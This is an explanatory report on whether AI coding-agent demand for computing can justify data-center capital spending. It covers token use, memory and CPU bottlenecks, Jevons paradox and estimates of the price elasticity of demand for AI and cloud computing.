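# Can AI-driven demand for software sustain the hardware build-out, and will the component shortages last?

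## How demand for software becomes demand for hardware

The AI build-out is the construction and equipping of data centers to train and run artificial intelligence. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together plan $720–740 billion of capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as servers, buildings and power equipment) for 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). AI has made software much cheaper to write. If people respond by wanting much more of it, writing and running the extra programs will both require computers, which will create demand for the new data centers.

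Is the demand created by cheaper software large and lasting enough to justify the spending on hardware? Are the shortages of chips, memory and electricity that came with the build-out permanent? Both answers depend on how demand for software leads to orders for chips.

### From a request to a program

Suppose the owner of a small plumbing firm types "build me an invoicing tool" into a coding agent such as GitHub Copilot, Claude Code or Codex. A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and corrects code over many steps with little human direction. It uses a language model, a file of billions of numbers ("weights") that together encode how text tends to continue. Software splits the plumber's request into about six tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. AI companies measure and bill a model's input and output in tokens. The model then produces its answer one token at a time.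 Running a trained model to answer requests is called inference.

The model's first answer is usually a small instruction, such as "list the files in this folder". An ordinary program carries it out, and the agent adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model for the next instruction. This loop repeats many times, until the model marks the job as done or the plumber steps in.

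In *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measured the loop in records of 13.5 million GitHub Copilot sessions from the first week of June 2026. The median session had 3 user requests, 15 model calls and 13 tool calls, and took about four minutes. The median model call had 68,000 tokens of input and 247 of output, excluding any reasoning text. Multiplying the medians gives roughly a million input tokens for one short session. Building an invoicing tool from scratch is probably more like one of the long sessions. One session in ten had 100 or more model calls, which at the same rate means at least about seven million input tokens.

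The input is so large because the model keeps no memory between calls, so the agent sends the history again each time. If every round adds *k* tokens, the model processes *k* + 2*k* + … + *nk* = *kn*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens over *n* rounds. At 1,000 new tokens a round, a 100-round conversation is only 100,000 tokens long, but the model processes about five million. Agents shorten the history when it nears the model's limit, which slows the growth. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, most of them from 2025, on fixing 500 real software bugs with the full history carried forward. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-round chat about code. So a plumber who goes from asking a chatbot about invoices to having an agent build an invoicing tool may use far more tokens.

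### The accelerator and its memory

Inference consists mostly of multiplying and adding very long lists of numbers. An accelerator is a chip built to do this arithmetic quickly by running thousands of simple units at once. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs).

An accelerator's speed depends on how fast memory can deliver numbers to it, as well as on how fast it does arithmetic. If a model has 100 billion weights at one byte each, and the chip must fetch all of them for every token it produces, each token requires reading 100 gigabytes. At 500 gigabytes a second, about what a good server gets from ordinary DRAM (the working memory used in almost every computer and phone), the chip could produce five tokens a second. At the 5,000 gigabytes a second that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) provides, it could produce fifty. HBM consists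 of DRAM chips stacked on top of one another and mounted right beside the accelerator, with far more connections than a separate memory module could have. Joining the accelerator chip and the HBM into one unit is a separate manufacturing step called advanced packaging. A producer that has plenty of accelerator chips but too little HBM, or too few packaging machines, cannot ship finished accelerators.

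Operators reduce the problem by processing many users' requests together, so that one fetch of the weights serves them all. But each conversation also needs its own KV cache, a store of intermediate results that saves the model from reprocessing the whole history at every call. In *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution*, Raj, Kundu and colleagues (2025) found that a GPU's output rose as they grouped more requests together, then began to level off. They attributed the levelling off to the growing caches, which take up more of the GPU's memory capacity and bandwidth.

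Long agent sessions make the caches large. In the Copilot records, about 63,000 of the 68,000 input tokens in a median call came from a cache. When users answered within two minutes, at least 95 percent of the next call's input was typically still cached. Liu and colleagues found that almost nothing was left after a pause of more than ten minutes, and the accelerator had to process the history again. A long pause therefore requires either memory to hold the conversation or computation to rebuild it.

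### Why agents also need ordinary processors

A server CPU is the general-purpose processor that runs ordinary programs in a data center, with DRAM as its working memory. In a chatbot exchange, it only turns the text into tokens, sends them to the GPU and turns the GPU's output back into text. The GPU does perhaps 90 percent of the work, according to Quartz.

An agent gives the CPU more work. To build the invoicing tool, it has to open files, set up a database, start the half-finished program and run tests, such as checking that the sales tax is correct. None of these steps suits an accelerator. In the Copilot data, 35 percent of tool uses fetched a file and 17 percent ran a command. Some of this work runs on the user's computer and adds no demand for data centers. The rest runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment often hosted on a rented server.

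The size of the extra load is unsettled. Raj and colleagues, some of whom work for Intel, which sells server CPUs, found that running code took between 25 and 65 percent of a coding agent's time in laboratory tests. In the Copilot records, tools took about 5 percent of the time and model calls about 85 percent. The laboratory tests used fairly small models, which answer quickly, so tools took a larger share of the time. The highest figure came from the machine with the faster GPU, which suggests that the CPU's share grows as accelerators improve. The Copilot figure is the better guide to everyday coding in mid-2026. Neither figure measures how many CPUs a data center must buy, because a sandbox can keep occupying memory while the model is answering or the user is away.

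### Running the finished program

Once the tool works, the agent stops and the program runs on a server. Each time the plumber bills a customer, a CPU calculates the total, looks up the address and produces a document. If that takes a tenth of a second of processor time, 5,000 invoices a year use one CPU core for about eight minutes. The program may still hold some DRAM around the clock, depending on how the plumber hosts it. A million little-used programs could therefore take up a lot of memory but very little processing time.

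Running the program requires an accelerator only if the program itself calls a model, for example to read the figures off a photographed receipt. Each receipt then requires some inference, and that demand continues as long as the firm uses the program.

This equipment needs electricity for both computing and cooling. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research organization Epoch AI, put OpenAI's data centers at 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, with computing power equal to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 accelerators. That is a little over one kilowatt for each H100's worth of computing, roughly the power of a microwave oven running continuously.

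### Training

Before anyone could ask for an invoicing tool, a developer had to train the model by running enormous amounts of text through it and adjusting its weights until its predictions improved. Training needs the same kinds of accelerator, HBM and electricity as inference, with thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. The plumber's request adds nothing to the cost of training, because the developer had already paid it.

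OpenAI and Anthropic also spend heavily on computing for research and development. Epoch AI estimates from reported figures that OpenAI's computing in 2025 was split about equally between inference and research and development, including training. It estimates from press reports that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, spent $4.1 billion on research and development computing that year and $2.7 billion on inference. Much of the research spending goes to work that never reaches customers. Denain and Wu (2026) report in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the run that produces the finished model costs less than the rest of the research computing combined, which includes experiments, generating artificial training text, and models that companies never release.

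Inference grows with customer use, but training grows when developers decide to compete harder and can raise the money. Training can therefore grow well beyond customer demand for a while. The two also use the same machines. Anthropic schedules training around peak hours of customer use to save money, according to an unnamed source in Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026).

### Three sources of demand

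In discussions of the build-out, "demand" can mean the computing used to write software, to run it, or to do everything else people do with AI, including training. These differ in size and in what makes them grow.

The use of AI to write software has grown very fast. *State of AI* (2025) shows that programming rose from 11 percent of all tokens on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many companies' models, in May 2025 to around half in November. Programming's share is probably lower in the world as a whole, because OpenRouter attracts software developers. Token counts also overstate coding's share of computing, because so many of its tokens are read from a cache, which takes little computation.

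Good figures on the demand from running the software are scarce. Officials at Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft told investors that customers who run AI also buy more of their ordinary cloud services, according to S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026). The officials are describing their own companies' sales, and they don't separate new programs from old ones that have become busier. Some of the new load comes from software using other software. For example, an invoicing tool does more work if a customer's AI purchasing agent checks it every hour than if a plumber opens it once a week. ServeTheHome's *Building a Dense Agentic AI CPU Rack Today* quotes the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare as saying in June 2026 that AI bots had overtaken people in internet traffic.

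Coding agents use a smaller share of AI computing than the attention paid to them might suggest. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that the five best-equipped AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta) used less than half of the world's working AI computing at the end of 2025. Likely candidates for the rest include the systems that choose social media posts and advertisements, smaller developers, freely downloadable models, and sound and image generation. If the other four developers divided their computing as OpenAI did, serving customers took roughly a quarter of the world total or less, and writing software was only part of that.

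The build-out serves all three, so software alone doesn't have to justify it. Meta, for example, can use its accelerators to rank advertisements without selling any tokens to customers. Software still matters more than its share at the end of 2025 implies, because demand for the leading models grew in early 2026. Epoch AI describes that growth as explosive, and it was strongest for coding and other work by agents.

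The three partly overlap. A receipt reader inside the invoicing tool counts as both running software and AI inference. AI developers also use their own coding agents heavily. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that such use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices customers pay, had been doubling roughly every month. Because this is software writing done for training, adding separate estimates of software writing and training would count it twice.

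### How the two questions interact

Shortages raise prices, which limits demand. The cost of renting a GPU for an hour rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, which Epoch AI attributes mainly to Anthropic and OpenAI securing capacity. The plumber, who needs a few million tokens once, would hardly notice the increase, but a company that runs thousands of agents all day might run fewer of them or choose a smaller model.

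Shortages make the current market hard to interpret. Sales of computing understate demand, because customers would buy more at ordinary prices. Scarcity also raises the price of computing, so revenue per chip makes the investment look better than it would with ample supply. The build-out itself becomes more expensive too. Memory prices have climbed since late 2025, so a given budget buys fewer servers, and record capital expenditure adds less capacity than it appears to.

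New capacity will test demand by lowering prices, and it is arriving quickly. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in the year to November 2026, while the raw computing power of its AI chips grew 2.6 times. Even so, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply.

Prices fall when supply catches up and also when customers lose interest, so a fall in prices alone would not show whether demand can sustain the build-out. The quantity sold distinguishes the two cases. If computing becomes a third cheaper and customers buy twice as much, they spend a third more than before, and the new data centers pay for themselves. If they buy only a tenth more, total spending drops by about a quarter, and the shortage ends with losses for the companies that built data centers to relieve it.

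## When cheaper software and computing raise the demand for hardware, in theory

AI industry leaders often use the term "Jevons paradox", according to *Will Neural Scaling Laws Activate Jevons' Paradox in AI Labor Markets?* (2025). The paradox occurs when using a resource more efficiently raises its total use. If it holds for computing, chips that do more work per dollar will increase demand for chips. The economist William Stanley Jevons's original argument was about coal and was narrower than the modern one.

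### Jevons on coal

Jevons feared that Britain would run short of cheap coal. Many of his contemporaries expected more efficient engines and furnaces to make the supply last longer, but in *The Coal Question* (1865) Jevons called it "wholly a confusion of ideas" to equate economical use of fuel with lower consumption.

Jevons's example was the blast furnace. If a furnace needs less coal for each ton of iron, ironmaking becomes more profitable. The profits attract new capital, the price of iron falls, and customers buy more of it. Eventually there are so many more furnaces that they burn more coal in total, though each burns less. In Scotland, Jevons reported, ironmakers had cut the coal used per ton of iron to less than a third, and their total consumption had risen tenfold. Iron output must therefore have grown more than thirtyfold. Saving coal was only one reason for this growth, and a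 book that Jevons quotes attributes just "some part" of the iron trade's growth to it.

Efficiency also opened up new uses. Thomas Savery's early steam engine wasted so much heat that it was too expensive to run, so it went unused and burned no coal. Later engines were cheap enough to drain mines and then to drive factories. In 1865 the steam plough was close to competing with horses. The plumber's invoicing tool is similar, because paying a programmer to build it wasn't worthwhile, but paying for a few million tokens may be.

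Jevons did not apply the argument to coal burned at home, which was about a third of the total. He thought households could burn less and that most of the coal they saved would stay in the ground. He also allowed that consumption might not rise in every trade, and relied on growth in one trade to stimulate others. His larger forecast fared badly because he did not foresee substitutes such as oil and hydroelectric power. John Maynard Keynes called the forecast "overstrained and exaggerated" in 1936, according to Monthly Review's *Capitalism and the Curse of Energy Efficiency*.

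### Price elasticity

Whether total use rises depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. If this elasticity, *ε*, is the same at every price, halving the price of a computation multiplies the number bought by 2^*ε* and total spending by half that, or 2^(*ε*−1).

| Elasticity | Computations bought | Total spending |
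|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 1.41 | × 0.71 |
| 1.0 | × 2.00 | × 1.00 |
| 1.2 | × 2.30 | × 1.15 |

The number of chips needed depends on why the cost fell. If each chip now does twice the work, 2.30 times as many computations need only 1.15 times as many chips. At an elasticity of 0.5, customers need 0.71 times as many chips, a drop of 29 percent. When the saving comes from more work per chip, the number of chips changes by the same factor as spending and rises only if the elasticity is above one.

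If computing gets cheaper because sellers charge less for the same chips, the number of chips rises by the full factor of 2.30 or 1.41. In the second case, the industry installs 41 percent more chips, but revenue from them falls by 29 percent.

These calculations hold only if suppliers pass the whole saving on to customers. A supplier with few rivals may keep some of it. If each chip does twice as much computation but the price of a computation falls by only 30 percent, customers whose demand has an elasticity of 1.2 buy 1.53 times as much computation and need 23 percent fewer chips.

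### What usually happens with energy

Energy economists call the extra use that follows a gain in efficiency "rebound". The Congressional Research Service's *Energy Efficiency and the Rebound Effect* gives the example of an electric heating system that becomes twice as efficient. It should use half as much electricity, but heating is now cheaper, so the owner may keep the house warmer. A rebound of 100 percent cancels the saving. Anything above that is the Jevons paradox, which these economists call "backfire". With an elasticity of 0.5, doubling efficiency saves 29 percent instead of the expected 50, a rebound of about 41 percent.

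Backfire does not seem to be the normal result. Greening, Greene and Difiglio (2000), in *Energy efficiency and consumption*, reviewed the American evidence and found rebound estimates ranging from "very low to moderate". Borenstein (2013), in *A Microeconomic Framework for Evaluating Energy Efficiency Rebound And Some Implications*, reached a similar conclusion from illustrative calculations for cars and lighting. He separates the substitution effect, in which people use more of the cheaper service and less of other things, from the income effect, in which they spend the money they saved. The income effect is fairly small because most goods contain much less energy per dollar than fuel does. For a free improvement in fuel economy, he puts the income effect at about 14 percent of the gasoline saved.

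Energy is an imperfect guide to AI, because Borenstein studies consumers who already own the appliance, whereas Jevons wrote about industry, and people are still finding new uses for computing. But anyone who predicts a rebound above 100 percent needs evidence that computing is unusual. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (Hull and Sattath, 2026) lists estimates for cloud computing from 0.5 to 1.2, which fall on both sides of the threshold.

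Borenstein also describes a rebound that works through the market price. When some users need less oil, the price falls and others use more. In his examples, this rebound undoes between 17 and 76 percent of the saving, and the share is largest when supply responds least to price. If supply were completely fixed, the price would fall until buyers used all of it, and the rebound would be 100 percent. The supply of AI chips is close to fixed in the short run, so during a shortage every chip can stay in use even if demand is inelastic and models become more efficient. Full data centers are therefore not evidence of a Jevons paradox.

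### Cheaper computing or better models?

Elasticity describes a movement along the demand curve, in which the same customers buy more of the same thing because its price fell. The plumber who orders a second tool because tokens got cheaper is an example. The curve itself shifts when customers want more at the same price. This happens if a new model can do the firm's taxes for the first time and the plumber pays the old price per token for it.

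Popular versions of this argument assume that demand responds strongly to price. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) asserts that each tenfold fall in the cost of inference expands the market more than tenfold, but it doesn't estimate an elasticity. In *Why the AI capex cycle is built to persist*, Eiswert, who manages investments at T. Rowe Price, draws a demand curve that becomes almost flat below $35, so that customers absorb any new capacity with little fall in price. The curve is an illustration and isn't based on data.

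Borenstein warns about the same confusion in energy. Personal computers became more efficient while their use grew rapidly, but the vast majority of that growth was unrelated to their electricity bills. Even Jevons's steam engines became not only more economical but also smaller and easier to move, which made them useful in more places.

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) reports that weekly traffic on OpenRouter grew from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, almost 14,000-fold. The posted prices of existing models did not fall, but new models offered more for the money, so the quality-adjusted price fell by about 70 percent a year, or roughly 25-fold over the period. If that fall caused all the growth, the price elasticity of demand would be about 3. But the figures are equally consistent with an elasticity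 of 0.8. In that case, the lower price would explain 13-fold growth, and new customers, new abilities and agents that use more tokens per job would explain a further thousandfold increase.

The venture investor Tunguz notes in *There's not enough AI* that the price of Google's flagship Gemini model rose eightfold over four generations. Growth in the use of ever more expensive models can't be a response to lower prices per token, so it also suggests that demand itself has shifted. However, Tunguz expects cheaper models to take over the work for which the flagships become too expensive.

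A shift in demand can fill data centers as well as a response to lower prices can, even if the price elasticity of demand is below one. But that shift depends on whether models keep improving or new customers keep arriving. If both stopped, cheaper chips alone might not sustain spending.

### Computing as an ingredient of software

Nobody wants computing for its own sake. A software company buys it along with human work, and its demand for computing depends on how it combines the two. The Hicks–Marshall rule, which Angrist (2017), in *Notes on Labor Demand*, calls the "fundamental law of factor demand", gives the elasticity of demand for an ingredient. For computing it is

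(1 − *s*)*σ* + *sε*

Here *s* is computing's share of the cost of software, and *ε* is now the elasticity of demand for software. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily computing replaces human work. It is the percentage by which the ratio of computing to human work rises when the price of computing falls by one percent relative to wages.

If computing becomes one percent cheaper, software costs *s* percent less to make. If competition makes companies pass this saving on, customers buy *sε* percent more software, which requires *sε* percent more computing. Companies also use more computing and fewer people to make each program, which adds another (1 − *s*)*σ* percent to the demand for computing. Here 1 − *s* is the share of the cost that still goes to people, the only part that computing can replace.

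The following example assumes that computing is a tenth of the cost of software (*s* = 0.1) and that the elasticity of demand for software is 1.2. The last two columns allow for the change in computing's share of that cost as its price halves.

| Substitution (*σ*) | Elasticity of demand for computing | Computing used after its price halves | Spending on computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.35 | × 1.25 | × 0.63 |
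| 1 | 1.02 | × 2.03 | × 1.01 |
| 2 | 1.92 | × 3.71 | × 1.85 |

Demand for software is elastic in every row, yet in the first row spending on computing falls by more than a third. With *σ* at 0.25, cheaper computing would raise spending on computing only if the elasticity of demand for software exceeded 7.75. With *σ* at 2, spending on computing would rise even if customers wanted no extra software.

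The effect depends on whether AI assists programmers or replaces them. If a programmer must plan and check everything an agent writes, cheaper computing does not reduce wages, which are 90 percent of the cost. The company buys a little more computing per programmer, and its software gets only slightly cheaper. If agents can do whole jobs alone, the company can move money to computing from a wage bill nine times as large as its computing bill.

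It is uncertain which case applies. One estimate of the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is about 0.25. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) cites estimates of 0.5 to 0.7 for machinery and labor in the United States, but those concern traditional equipment. The elasticity between AI and human effort could also rise as agents need less supervision. The rule also assumes that wages stay fixed. If displaced programmers accept lower pay, companies have less reason to replace them, and demand for computing rises less.

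The rule is exact only for small price changes. Chirinko and Mallick (2011) showed in *The elasticity of derived demand, factor substitution, and product demand* that the standard derivations wrongly treated cost shares as constant. With *σ* at 2, a tenfold fall in the price of computing would raise its share of the cost from 10 to 53 percent and lower the elasticity of demand for computing from 1.92 to about 1.6. As computing takes over the remaining human work, that elasticity approaches 1.2, the elasticity of demand for software. How strongly customers respond to cheaper software therefore matters most once AI has replaced most of the human work. It also matters right away for people like the plumber, who never employed a programmer and for whom computing may be most of the cost.

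### Saturation, attention and budgets

An elasticity that starts above one can fall below it as the price drops. Hull and Sattath use a straight-line demand curve in which customers buy one unit at a price of 1 and three more units for each unit the price falls. The elasticity starts at 3 and reaches 1 when the price has fallen by a third, at which point spending peaks at 1.33 times its original level. At a tenth of the original price, customers buy 3.7 times as much as they did at first but spend 63 percent less. Demand for software could saturate like this once companies have automated the tasks worth automating.

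The usual reply to the concern that demand will level off is that new uses will appear. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) argues that cheap software leads people to ask which further purposes are worth a program, rather than whether one is feasible. It leaves open whether demand will grow more than proportionally as software gets cheaper. Jevons's example of the steam plough, a new use for coal, supports the reply, but household coal shows that demand for some uses does level off.

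People also have limited time to describe what they want, check the result and use it. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), which applies Jevons's idea to the use of AI for evaluation, treats the total cost of a usable result, including human review, as the relevant price. If a new feature takes $10 of computing and $90 of a reviewer's time, halving the price of computing makes the feature only 5 percent cheaper. Borenstein points out that any demand curve already reflects limits on time, just as demand for airline tickets reflects how long people are willing to spend traveling. Limited time is therefore a reason to expect a low elasticity, but adjusting a measured elasticity for it would count it twice.

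Machines can take over some of the checking. *The Headless Firm* (2026) argues that when tokens get cheaper, models use more of them to check their own work, so a shortage of human attention would increase demand for computing. It acknowledges, however, that the cost of a mistake grows with the value of the transaction and doesn't fall when chips get cheaper. A plumber may be satisfied with an agent that checks its own invoices, but a bank may still want a person to approve a large payment.

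The last limit is customers' budgets, since spending more on computing means spending less on something else unless incomes grow. How soon this matters depends on the elasticity of demand. At an elasticity of 1.2, halving the price ten times makes computing about a thousand times cheaper but only quadruples spending. At 2, the same fall in price multiplies spending by about a thousand, which no budget could support for long. Companies could also spend money on computing that they now pay in wages, but only where AI replaces human work.

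## How buyers respond to the price of AI and cloud computing

Cheaper computing raises total spending on computing only if the price elasticity of demand is above one. Economists have only recently tried to measure that elasticity for AI. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin 2025), an early study of the market for large language models, left open how buyers respond to price.

Buyers' response to price is hard to measure, mainly because better models cost more and also attract more customers, which can make it look as if customers hardly mind high prices. The ideal test would change one model's price and nothing else. But the owners of closed models, which other companies can run only with permission, seldom change their prices. In an average week of 2025, price changes affected less than 1 percent of closed-model traffic on OpenRouter, according to Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) in *The Emerging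 Market for Intelligence*.

### Different sellers of the same model

Demirer and colleagues studied open models, whose weights anyone can download and run. Many companies host these models and sell the output through OpenRouter, at prices that differ widely and change often. By December 2025, 14 open models had at least ten hosts each. Hosts of the same model run the same weights, so if one becomes cheaper than the others and gains traffic, a difference in model quality can't be the reason.

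The study used daily records of how many tokens each host sold of each model, about 32,500 observations in all. In simplified form, its preferred equation is

log(tokens) = −*ε* log(price) + *f* + *m* + *h*

Here *ε* is the elasticity, and *f* covers the host's speed, its delay before answering and the longest input it accepts. *m* accounts for the model's popularity that day, and *h* for how much of that model the host usually sells.

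Demirer and colleagues first estimated an elasticity of 0.55, allowing for the date and the host's features but not for the model. This is too low because cheap models are often worse. Comparing hosts of the same model raised the figure to 1.08. The full equation gave 1.11. It tests whether a host sells more of a model than usual, relative to its rivals, on days when its price is lower than usual relative to theirs.

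The estimate of just above one is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.22 and a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.7 to 1.5. Part of the response may also come from OpenRouter's software, which considers price when customers let it choose a host for them. A price cut can therefore bring a host more traffic without any customer noticing the cut.

The study also has records of companies that used AI models through Microsoft's Azure cloud between July 2023 and June 2025. Azure's customers include more large, established firms than OpenRouter's, but the elasticity estimate does not use their data. The records suggest that companies rarely shop around. More than half used a single model in any given month, and most of the others did over 90 percent of their work with one model.

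### From one seller to the whole market

Demirer and colleagues conclude that there is little room for a Jevons paradox in the short run, even though their estimate of price elasticity is above one. Some of the customers a host gains by cutting its price come from rivals and add nothing to total demand.

Suppose five hosts each sell 100 million tokens a day of the same model. One cuts its price by 10 percent and sells 11 million more, taking 8 million of those from the other four. Its own elasticity is about 1.1, but total sales grow by only 3 million tokens. If all five cut their prices by 10 percent, each gains 11 million tokens from its own cut and loses 8 million to the others' cuts. Total sales rise by 3 percent, so the market's elasticity is about 0.3.

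More generally, if a share *d* of a host's extra sales comes from similar rivals, the market's elasticity is (1 − *d*) times the host's. The host's elasticity is 1.11, so the market's is above one only if less than a tenth of the extra sales come from rivals. That seems unlikely, because the rivals sell the same model and software can switch between them automatically. Some of the extra sales probably also come from other models, which reduces the market's elasticity further.

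Demirer and colleagues did not measure *d*, and could not have estimated it with their preferred equation. The equation controls for each model's popularity on each day, so it measures only how the hosts divide that day's traffic. If every host cut its price and total traffic doubled, the doubling would be counted as a rise in the model's popularity. The study therefore provides a rough ceiling for the market's short-run elasticity, and the true figure could be far below it.

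An elasticity of 1.11 is surprisingly low for sellers of the same product. If customers always bought from the cheapest host, a small price cut would win nearly all of them. Hosts differ in speed and reliability, and many customers may not react to daily price changes. They might respond more strongly given more time, but much of that response would again be switching between hosts.

Demirer and colleagues accept that a Jevons paradox could still occur over longer periods. A company may take months to decide whether to use AI at all, and a price change that lasts a few days will hardly affect that decision. A later version of the study, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, appeared in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. It uses only the OpenRouter data, and the four findings in its abstract do not include an elasticity.

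### Different models

Zhang and colleagues compared different models rather than different sellers of one model. They matched OpenRouter's weekly traffic for 261 model versions, from February 2024 to May 2026, with posted prices and independent test scores. Each version is a fixed set of weights, so its abilities do not change after release.

After allowing for ability, speed and other features, a version with a 1 percent higher price had about 0.7 percent less traffic. The researchers tried to base this estimate on a sudden change in competition. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released models at about a tenth of its rivals' prices, which might have forced the rivals to cut theirs. But posted prices barely moved, and the same calculation gave similar results for every other eight-week period they tried. The estimate therefore comes from comparing cheap versions with expensive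 ones. If the expensive ones have advantages that the tests miss, it understates how much customers care about price.

Zhang and colleagues therefore set it beside several other estimates.

| Evidence | Elasticity for one model version |
|---|---|
| Comparison of cheap and expensive versions | 0.69 |
| The same, if customers switch more readily within one developer's range | 0.94 |
| Changes in a version's own list price | 0.87 |
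| Inferred from developers' profit margins | 1.39 to 1.87 |
| Inferred from the higher prices of more capable versions | 1.62 to 2.05 |

The estimates from profit margins assume that developers set prices to maximize profit. Such a developer would raise any price at which the elasticity is below one, because it would earn more revenue from fewer tokens. At the most profitable price, the profit on each token, as a share of its price, equals one divided by the elasticity. The median margin is 73 percent, which implies an elasticity of about 1.4 (1/0.73). The estimate rises to almost 1.9 if the developer takes into account that a price cut on one version draws customers away from its others. However, AI developers may be keeping prices low to win customers, which would make margins smaller than the profit-maximizing level and cause this method to overstate the elasticity.

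Like the estimate for hosts, all these figures include customers who switch from rival products. If one version has an elasticity of 2 but more than half of its extra customers come from other versions, the elasticity for AI as a whole is below 1.

A model's ability matters much more to these customers than its price. Other things being equal, a model that scores one standard deviation higher on the tests, which is roughly how far the best models improve in a year, has about 15 times the traffic. To keep the same share, a model that is a year behind would have to be about 50 times cheaper if the price elasticity is 0.69, or about four times cheaper if it is 1.87.

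Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 87 percent less than closed models with similar test scores. Yet open models' share of OpenRouter's traffic fell from 45 percent in August 2025 to 25 percent in December, as customers started using new closed models from xAI. Price matters more for simpler work. In late 2025, customers paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for work on search engine rankings but $0.17 for translation, where they chose much less capable models.

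### When list prices or bills rise

Most list prices stay where the developer first set them, but some have risen. Google raised the price of Gemini 2.5 Flash in July 2025, and DeepSeek raised the price of V4 Flash in August 2026. Zhang and colleagues describe both increases as the end of a promotional price, after customers had adopted the model. Because so many customers used these two models, the average price of versions already on sale rose by about 11 percent a year when weighted by traffic, whereas the unweighted average fell by 14 percent a year.

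Customers react slowly to such changes because a company has to test a new model on its own work and adapt its software before it can switch. Zhang and colleagues estimate that customers make about 12 percent of the remaining adjustment each week, so half of the full adjustment takes about five and a half weeks.

If the developer of a closed model doubled its price and the elasticity were 0.87, the estimate from list-price changes, the model would lose about 7 percent of its share in the first week, 35 percent after ten weeks and 45 percent in the end. The developer's revenue would still be 9 percent higher. But the confidence interval for the elasticity runs from 0.36 to 1.49, so revenue could rise by more than half or fall by more than a quarter. The estimate pools price changes on many closed models and does not show how customers reacted to either of the two increases above.

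Most customers who leave a model after a price increase probably move their work to another model. Switching to a smaller model frees some accelerators, which helps ease the hardware shortage, but switching to a rival's model of similar size frees none.

Buyers can also lower their bills by using cheaper models, even when list prices don't change. Fradkin's figures show OpenRouter's traffic growing from about 50 billion to 250 billion tokens a day between January and April 2025, while daily revenue grew only from about $85,000 to $200,000. Average revenue per million tokens fell from $1.70 to $0.80. Fradkin valued all the tokens at April prices, so the whole drop comes from a shift toward cheaper or free models. Some of that shift came from new work, since traffic to Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and inexpensive model that Google released in February, grew without an obvious drop in the use of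 comparable models.

The average price that customers paid per token stayed roughly constant over 2025. They used the falling cost of AI mainly to get better models, and the median test score of the models in use, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44. Demirer and colleagues write in the journal version of their study that companies "are upgrading to more capable models as prices fall" (quoted by the blogger asator in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*). A company that upgrades may spend as much as before, even though its old model has become far cheaper.

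Company budgets and billing methods also affect how buyers respond to price. A company that caps its AI spending at $1,000 a month and always reaches the cap buys 500 million tokens at $2 per million and a billion at $1. Its spending is the same at either price, so its elasticity is exactly one. Revenue from such customers grows only when they raise the cap, which they are more likely to do if the tokens are earning or saving them money.

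Under a flat subscription, an extra token costs the user nothing, so the price of tokens does not restrain use until the user reaches the plan's limit. If the seller switches to usage-based billing, the user pays for each extra token, and a programmer may stop running an agent on minor jobs even though the list price of tokens is unchanged. Estimates from OpenRouter do not capture the effect of this switch, because its customers already pay for each token.

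### Cloud computing

Companies have rented ordinary computing from cloud providers for much longer than they have bought tokens. They usually rent virtual machines, each a share of a physical server that behaves like a separate computer. How companies respond to virtual machine prices helps show how they might respond to AI prices once AI becomes a routine business expense.

The highest estimate of price elasticity is 1.2, for Amazon's EC2 cloud service in 2013. Hull and Sattath attribute it to *Price Elasticity in the Enterprise Computing Resource Market*, by Jiang, Lee and Zomaya, which also found demand for buying or renting whole servers "extremely inelastic".

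The two markets may differ because companies were switching to the cloud. In 2013 many still ran their programs on their own machines, and a lower cloud price could persuade them to move. Such moves would add to demand for Amazon's EC2, but much of the computing would have happened anyway, so demand for computing as a whole would have been less elastic than demand for EC2. The finding that server buyers respond little to price also matters for shortages, because such buyers will pay more for scarce equipment before they buy much less of it.

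More recent estimates are lower. Hull and Sattath report that Jin, Peng and Wang's *Firm Inertia in the Public Cloud* (2026) finds average elasticities between 0.63 and 0.94 for different groups of virtual machines. At those values, halving the price would reduce spending by 4 to 23 percent. These figures may be too high for the cloud as a whole, because customers can switch from one group of machines to another. Brand and colleagues' *Reliability and Pricing in Cloud Computing* (2025) estimates an elasticity of about 0.5 when customers choose between regular machines and cheaper "spot" machines, which the provider can take back at short notice.

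Cloud customers are also slow to switch products. Jin (2026), in *Sticky Consumers and Cloud Welfare*, used a provider's customer records to study switches between products in the same series at the same data center, which are especially easy to make. Many customers still kept their existing product, mostly because of obstacles inside their own organizations. Estimates based on short periods may therefore miss part of customers' eventual response to prices.

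The cloud studies reflect the behavior of large companies better than the OpenRouter data does. Jin, Peng and Wang found an elasticity slightly above one for one category of large customers. But virtual machines mostly run programs that a company already has, and a lower price doesn't let them do anything new. AI buyers are still discovering what models can do for them, so their long-run response to price could be stronger. The cloud estimates are better evidence about demand for the server CPUs and memory that existing programs need than about demand for accelerators.

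### Traffic and prices since 2024

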